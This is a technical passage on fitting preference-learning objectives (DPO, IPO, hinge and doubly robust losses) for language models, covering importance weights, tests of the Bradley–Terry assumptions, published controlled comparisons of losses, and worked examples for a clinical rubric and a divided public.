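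### Weights for long responses

Importance weights are manageable for three responses but much less so for text, because the weight of a whole response is a product over its tokens. If the new policy makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more likely, the weight is about 145. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, warn that such ratios can span several orders of magnitude, so that a handful of records dominates the average. A good preference model doesn't solve this problem, because the correction multiplies differences in weight by $Z-\hat g$, which remains noisy even when $\hat g$ is perfect, since annotators disagree.

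Xu and colleagues clip large weights, which reduces variance but adds bias. In the running example, capping the weight of $b$ at 2 gives 0.589 with the useless preference model, the same value as if the developer had misstated the reference probability. After clipping, the estimate depends on the preference model again. Weighting each token separately is more stable, but Han and Hu show that the result is the gradient of a surrogate objective. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise for policy gradients, in which each token's weight covers only the tokens up to that point.

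The KL penalty also helps limit the importance weights. At the optimum of the win-rate objective, no weight exceeds $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ but about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. IPO and the direct estimate avoid importance weights.

### Reaching the optimum

A well-chosen objective can still give poor results if training optimizes it badly. Zhang and Ranganath used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on several versions of the win rate, treating a judge model's preferences as the true ones. On HH, the trained models' win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. Weaker KL penalties should have allowed higher win rates but did not consistently produce them, and using the judge's exact preferences did not reliably help. How far each run reduced its own training loss predicted the final win rate better than the choice of $h$, $\beta$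 or preference model did.

DPO is easier to optimize, but its loss can fall even as the win rate falls, for instance when training moves probability to poor responses that aren't in the dataset. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing among DPO checkpoints by measured win rate and running reinforcement learning from several random seeds.

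## Testing the assumptions and choosing an objective

To choose a preference loss, a developer can first decide which quantity training should recover, then find out which assumption fails. The developer can then pick the loss whose limit comes closest to that quantity and check whether the answer changes with how often each pair is compared.

### Naming the quantity

The same labels can favour different responses, depending on the objective. In the running example, $a$ would win a head-to-head vote against either alternative, but $b$ has the highest win rate against an opponent that produces the three responses equally often. Average reward could favour $a$ or $b$, because anonymous labels don't determine average reward. A developer may also want the preference probabilities, for example to flag prompts on which people are split. A model that gives each response a single score can't reproduce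 those probabilities here, but a model that takes both responses as input can.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) considers language models that predict events and are trained on comparisons that depend on what happened. The fitted scores reflect how often an outcome wins a comparison, which is easy to mistake for how often it occurs.

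For the win rate, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that the data only have to determine the preference probabilities on pairs that the policy and its opponent would produce. A developer who names an opponent therefore also knows which pairs to label.

### Checking predictions against choices

The most direct test compares predicted preference probabilities with annotators' actual choice rates. A developer with many labels per pair can make this comparison for each pair. In the running example, the equal-frequency logistic fit predicts that $b$ beats $a$ 59% of the time, but the true rate is 45%.

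Most pairs in a training set have only one label, so the developer has to group held-out comparisons by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with its observed win rate. Errors within a group can cancel. If the model predicts 0.75 for every pair in a group, but the true rates are 0.60 for half the pairs and 0.90 for the rest, the average prediction is still correct. Grouping by response is worse, because a logistic model fitted with a separate free score for each response matches each response's total wins however wrong the model is.

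A sharper test uses a second model, a pair model, that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner without computing separate scores. The developer compares its held-out loss with that of the score model. In the running example, a pair model that had learned the true rates would have a loss 0.059 lower per label, a difference that about 200 held-out labels would usually reveal. The two models should be of similar size, or the pair model may have a lower loss for reasons unrelated to Bradley–Terry.

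*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether comparisons among a fixed set of items fit the model. The test needs roughly as much data as estimating the items' scores, but few prompts have enough labels for either.

White's information matrix test compares average curvature with average squared gradient, which are equal when the model is right. For the logistic loss with linear scores, the difference on one record simplifies to

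$$(y-\sigma)(1-2\sigma)\,zz^\top,$$

where $\sigma$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins, $y$ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and $z$ is the difference in features. The test therefore adds up prediction errors and gives no weight to pairs that the model calls even. This creates a blind spot. When three equal groups of annotators have rankings that form a cycle, the equal-frequency fit predicts 0.5 for every pair, although the true rates are 2/3. The two matrices are then exactly equal, so more data doesn't help.

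The information matrix test also tends to perform poorly in small samples. A final layer with 4,096 weights gives more than eight million distinct matrix entries, so the developer has to choose a few to test in advance. A rejection doesn't indicate which assumption failed.

### Labelling whole triples

Labels on all three pairs among three responses can separate a wrong link from the lack of a common score. With $n$ independent labels per pair, the estimated curl of the log-odds has a variance of about

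$$\frac1n\left[\frac{1}{p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})}+\frac{1}{p_{bc}(1-p_{bc})}+\frac{1}{p_{ac}(1-p_{ac})}\right].$$

In the running example, the curl is 2.74, and 100 labels per pair estimate it with a standard error of 0.54. Smaller violations take more labels to detect. In the two-type example of Shirali and colleagues, the curl is 0.23, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 1,800 labels per pair.

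The average squared curl over many triples needs a correction because sampling error inflates the squares. With 20 labels per pair on evenly matched responses, the average is about 0.6 even when the true curl is zero. Wills and colleagues leave practical estimators of triangle curl to future work, but subtracting the estimated variance is a natural first step. This correction fails when one response wins all of a pair's labels, because the estimated log-odds are then infinite.

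Counting cycles avoids the logarithms. Suppose different annotators label the three pairs once each. In the running example, they produce the cycle in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$ with probability 0.55 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.209. The reverse cycle has probability 0.45 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0135. The curl is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, so Bradley–Terry holds on a triple exactly when both cycles are equally likely.

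To pool triples from different prompts, the developer collects two independent sets of labels for each triple. Each set scores 1 for a cycle in one direction, −1 for a cycle in the other and 0 for no cycle. The product of a triple's two scores has a mean of zero if Bradley–Terry holds and a positive mean if it fails. If every triple resembled the running example, about 260 triples, or 1,560 labels, would give an 80% chance of detecting the failure.

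Mistaken labels also create curl. If the true scores are 5, 4 and 0 and annotators flip 5% of labels, the recorded choices have a curl of 0.71. A developer who knows the flip rate $e$ can replace each recorded rate $p$ with $(p-e)/(1-2e)$ before computing log-odds. In the running example, correcting for a 2% flip rate raises the curl from 2.74 to 3.22, so flips at that rate can't explain the curl.

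No other link function fits this triple either, because it violates strong stochastic transitivity. No common score can account for a triple that fails this check. Passing is less conclusive. None of these tests detects the problem in the summarization example, where three types of annotator disagree but their pooled choices have zero curl.

### Repeated labels and reweighted fits

Asking the same annotator twice separates noise from disagreement, which anonymous single labels cannot do. In the running example, each annotator is perfectly consistent and would repeat their choice between $a$ and $b$ every time, yet two different annotators would agree only 50.5% of the time. If everyone instead chose $a$ at random with probability 0.55, both rates of agreement would be 50.5%.

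This test overstates consistency if people remember their earlier answers, and it doesn't measure how much they care. Even one annotator may hold several orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that cycles in a language model's repeated choices can come from mixing coherent orderings, and fits a model that recovers those orderings. So when a developer uses an AI judge for labels, a cycle in the judge's averaged choices doesn't prove that each choice was incoherent.

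The last test, which needs no new labels, is to change the weight on each kind of pair and refit. The logistic fit is a projection weighted by comparison frequencies, so reweighting leaves its limit unchanged if the model is right and usually changes it if the model is wrong. In the running example, reweighting can move $b$'s lead over $a$ anywhere from −0.20 to 2.54, so it can reverse their order. With true scores of 5, 4 and 0 and a 5% flip rate, the first response's lead over the second ranges from 0.18 to 0.89, so their order stays the same.

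Reweighting can also expose a restricted policy class. If a reward model's scores barely move but DPO's implicit rewards reverse, as in the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, the problem is more likely to be the language model. The developer should first rerun both fits with new random seeds to see how much the results vary without reweighting. If the data omit one of the three pairs in a triple, reweighting reveals nothing, because the scores can match the other two pairs perfectly at any weights.

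### Misfit in real preference data

The clearest published evidence that standard choice models fit human votes poorly concerns ties. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested two standard extensions of Bradley–Terry on votes from Chatbot Arena. Both extensions use a single tie threshold shared by all pairs of chatbots, which makes a tie more likely when two scores are close. Both had errors above 10% on tie outcomes. Giving each pair its own threshold, built from a few parameters per chatbot, reduced these errors by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit to wins and losses by a comparable amount.

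An improvement this large is probably not due only to the extra parameters, though adding parameters nearly always helps a model fit its own data. It means the chance of a win depended on more than the difference between two scores. Most preference datasets would not show this, because developers usually discard ties before training. The result also concerns whole chatbots, and is only weak evidence about several responses to one prompt.

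Published cycle rates often come from AI judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of tests, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. These rates need a baseline because even annotators who follow Bradley–Terry exactly produce some cycles by chance. For three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and one label per pair, they would produce a cycle 12.7% of the time. But if a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, each cycle is a real violation of transitivity.

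Neither result measures curl in human judgments of responses to one prompt. The evidence on that question is more indirect, such as the Pew survey simulations by Shirali and colleagues. A developer with a new dataset can't assume either that Bradley–Terry fits or that it fails badly, so a few hundred well-chosen triples would be worth collecting.

### Three losses on the running example

With free scores and unlimited data, the three common losses give these scores for $a$, $b$ and $c$.

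| Loss | All pairs equally common | 80% $a$ against $b$, 10% each other pair |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.06, 1.43, 0 | 1.29, 1.18, 0 |
| Squared | 0.47, 0.63, 0 | 0.58, 0.52, 0 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |

With the uneven data, all three losses rank $a$ first, including the hinge loss, which ties $a$ with $b$ at equal frequencies. If the other two pairs share the remaining comparisons equally, the logistic and squared losses both switch to ranking $a$ first when comparisons of $a$ with $b$ make up more than 63.6% of the data. The hinge loss breaks its tie at 66.7%.

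Changing the loss therefore moved the switching point by about three percentage points, while changing the data reversed the result under two of the losses. A loss built for Kemeny's rule would keep the majority order at any of these frequencies but would not preserve the size of the gaps.

A misspecified fit is easier to interpret when the data are balanced. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) separates each pair's log-odds into a score difference and a cyclic part. In the running example, a least-squares version of this split gives scores of 1.32, 2.03 and 0, plus 0.91 on each step around the triangle from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ and back to $a$. The paper notes that, in complete and balanced designs, a misspecified fit can be read as recovering the score part, but the cyclic part remains in people's choices.

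### What each objective keeps

The table lists what each objective preserves with unlimited data when only one assumption fails. The results in the first two failure columns apply when developers draw both responses in a pair independently from one distribution and the policy can represent any distribution.

| Objective | Wrong link | No common score | Restricted policy class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO, reward models) | Order of scores, but not gaps | Order of weighted win rates | No guarantee for DPO; two-stage RLHF with the true reward does at least as well as the reference policy |
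| Squared (IPO) | Order of scores, with gaps equal to scaled win-rate differences | Order and differences of weighted win rates | No guarantee |
| Hinge (SLiC) | Majority choice on an isolated pair; ties possible among several responses | Majority choice on an isolated pair only | No guarantee |
| Learned link (Kallus's learners) | Optimal policy for a KL budget | No guarantee | No bound on the distance from the optimal policy |
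| Auxiliary-variable (AuxDPO) | Same as DPO | Same as DPO | RLHF's solution near the reference policy, when $\beta$ is large |
| Doubly robust (DRPO) | Best penalized win rate | Best penalized win rate | Best penalized win rate within the class |

Several entries hold only under further conditions. The learned-link result requires that the same choice curve apply to all prompts and that the comparisons cover the responses the reference policy would produce. Kallus notes that sampling both responses from the reference policy guarantees this coverage. The doubly robust result needs either correct reference probabilities or a correct preference model. AuxDPO matches DPO in the first two columns because its extra scores have nothing to correct when the policy is unrestricted.

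Only the doubly robust objective keeps the same target, the best penalized win rate the policy class allows, in every column. This matters because assumptions often fail together, as when a developer trains a small adapter on labels from people who disagree. But the guarantee is for the win rate, which may not be what the developer wants, and importance weights can become unstable on long responses.

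The table omits margins because they change the size of the fitted gaps without fixing any of these failures. Mohri and Zhong suggest that smaller margins on controversial pairs might reduce the harm from combining diverse preferences, but their theory assumes a correct ranking and doesn't test this suggestion.

### Controlled comparisons of losses

Papers that propose a loss usually choose their own models, data and settings. Three independent studies trained many methods with shared code.

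*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) tuned 17 algorithms with the same budget, trying three values for each of three settings. It used the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, human preference data and more than 3,500 training runs. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates per method on Llama and Mistral models. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with each method's published default settings and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

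| Study and test | Tuning | DPO | IPO | Hinge or SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spangher and colleagues, Reddit summaries, win rate over starting model | 27 settings | 69% | 69% | 48% |
| Spangher and colleagues, HH dialogues, win rate over starting model | 27 settings | 69% | 51% | 52% |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries, win rate | At least 6 × 4 | 91.2% | 91.4% | Not tested |
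| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | At least 6 × 4 | 19.0% | 19.1% | Not tested |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | Defaults, 5 seeds | 49.8% | 52.4% | 49.9% |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | Defaults | 83.9% | 81.4% | Not reported |

DPO and IPO are nearly tied in the tuned comparisons, apart from an 18-point gap on HH. Spangher and colleagues judged each model on 200 prompts, which gives a sampling error of about ±7 points on each win rate, so the gap is unlikely to be an accident of which prompts they used. But their judge was only 70% accurate, and their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss's shape.

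Gorbatovski and colleagues found a larger difference between two families of losses. *Pairwise* losses depend on the gap between the winner's and loser's scores, while *pointwise* losses raise the winner's score and lower the loser's separately. On Arena-Hard with the 8B model, four pairwise losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and four pointwise losses between 13.5% and 17.3%, with intervals of roughly ±2 points on each score. Results with the 3B model were mixed, and on Reddit summaries one of the pointwise losses had the highest win rate.

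Li reports that, of a set of 20 DPO variants, none significantly beat ordinary DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and concludes that the choice of loss function changes performance by only about one percentage point. The data don't support so small a figure, because with five seeds and the spread Li reports for DPO, a variant would need a true gain of roughly 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected significance test. SimPO was 11.5 points worse than DPO at this size, but at 7 billion parameters it was the best method tested, at 85.8%.

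The data shuffling also had a bug, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical training losses on all five seeds. When Li fixed the bug and reran some methods with three seeds, IPO scored 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, a gap of about eight standard errors. IPO's advantage didn't carry over to the 7B model, where DPO led by 2.5 points, or to other tasks. At 1.5B, five training methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of problems.

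### Whether data and tuning matter more

These results give some support to the objection that developers should worry about data and tuning instead of the loss. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, adjusting $\beta$ improved ASFT, a pointwise method, by 43.4 points on Reddit summaries and by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. Both gains exceed the 2.5-point spread among tuned pairwise losses on Arena-Hard. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) likewise found that DPO's performance depends strongly on the learning rate and $\beta$. The settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those that did best on downstream tests.

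Many reported gains from new losses are so small that tuning or chance could explain them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several margin methods with DPO using one training seed. The model trained with a fixed margin won 52.2% of comparisons with the DPO model, with an interval from 45.8% to 58.7%. That interval includes only the uncertainty from evaluating these two trained models, so training with a second seed could change the result by more than the interval suggests.

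The effects of data and tuning are also hard to separate. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares preference datasets while holding each model's DPO settings fixed. This is a sensible control, but if the best settings depend on the dataset, as Mahadik's results suggest, a dataset may do badly only because the settings don't suit it.

The objection holds for swapping one pairwise loss for another. A developer deciding between DPO and IPO will probably gain more from better preference pairs and a careful search over $\beta$ than from the choice of loss. That search should compare values of $\beta$ on the quantity named at the start, measured on held-out prompts, because validation loss is a poor guide.

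These results don't show that misspecification is harmless. None of the three studies varied how often each pair appeared while holding people's preferences constant, and an average benchmark score can't be used to tell whose preferences a model follows. Li's pairs came from models' own answers to mathematics problems, where people have little to disagree about. Data matter so much partly because the comparison frequencies help determine what the loss estimates when the choice model is wrong. Tuning can't remove this dependence. In the running example, changing $\beta$ rescales the gaps, but a logistic fit with all pairs compared equally often puts $b$ above $a$ at every $\beta$.

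### A single expert rubric

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarize patient notes, and ten clinicians compare summaries using one written rubric. The rubric treats factual errors as worse than omissions, and omissions as worse than poor style. The hospital wants to know the order of the summaries under the rubric and the relative size of the gaps between them.

Each clinician first relabels 50 old comparisons on which the rubric gives a clear answer, and a colleague labels the same ones. Suppose clinicians agree both with themselves and with each other 90.5% of the time. Independent label flips at a rate of 5% would produce both rates, since 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If clinicians agreed with themselves much more than with each other, they would probably be reading the rubric differently, and rewriting the rubric would help more than changing the loss.

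Next they label some whole triples. If the curl is close to zero after correction for flips, a common score is plausible and the main problem is the link. The hospital can then fit a reward model with a likelihood that allows for 5% flips. It should also try 4% and 6%, because estimates of large gaps are sensitive to the assumed rate. If clinicians make more mistakes on long notes, a learned link won't solve the problem, since it uses one curve for all prompts. Separate flip rates for short and long notes would be better.

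If the hospital can train only a small adapter, two-stage RLHF is safer than DPO, provided the reward model is accurate. Finally, the hospital refits the reward model with half the weight on pairs that differ in factual accuracy. The order should stay the same, and the gaps should barely change after the flip correction.

### A divided public

Suppose that the developer of a public chatbot has labels like those in the running example. Repeated labels show that each person is consistent, but two people agree about $a$ and $b$ only half the time. The triple has a large curl, and the preference between $a$ and $c$ is too weak for any score-difference model to fit. Neither a flip correction nor a learned link will help, so the developer has to decide what the chatbot should do when people disagree.

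If the developer wants to follow the majority, the answer is $a$, which Nash learning targets directly. A developer who instead wants to avoid answers that many people like least would favour $b$. If everyone has a consistent ranking, the pairwise rates imply that between 35% and 40% of people put $a$ last and at most 5% put $b$ last.

No objective in the table targets last places, but the win rate against an opponent that gives all three responses equally often also favours $b$. The developer can draw both responses in each pair from that opponent, train with IPO, and compute error bars by annotator. To check the choice, the developer varies how often the opponent gives $c$, splitting the rest equally between $a$ and $b$. Response $b$ stays ahead whenever $c$ makes up more than an eighth of the opponent's output.

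That condition could fail after the first round of training. The improved chatbot will seldom produce $c$, so if new comparisons come from its own output, most will be between $a$ and $b$, and the same loss will start to favour $a$. To keep the original goal, the developer should continue drawing comparisons from the original opponent.
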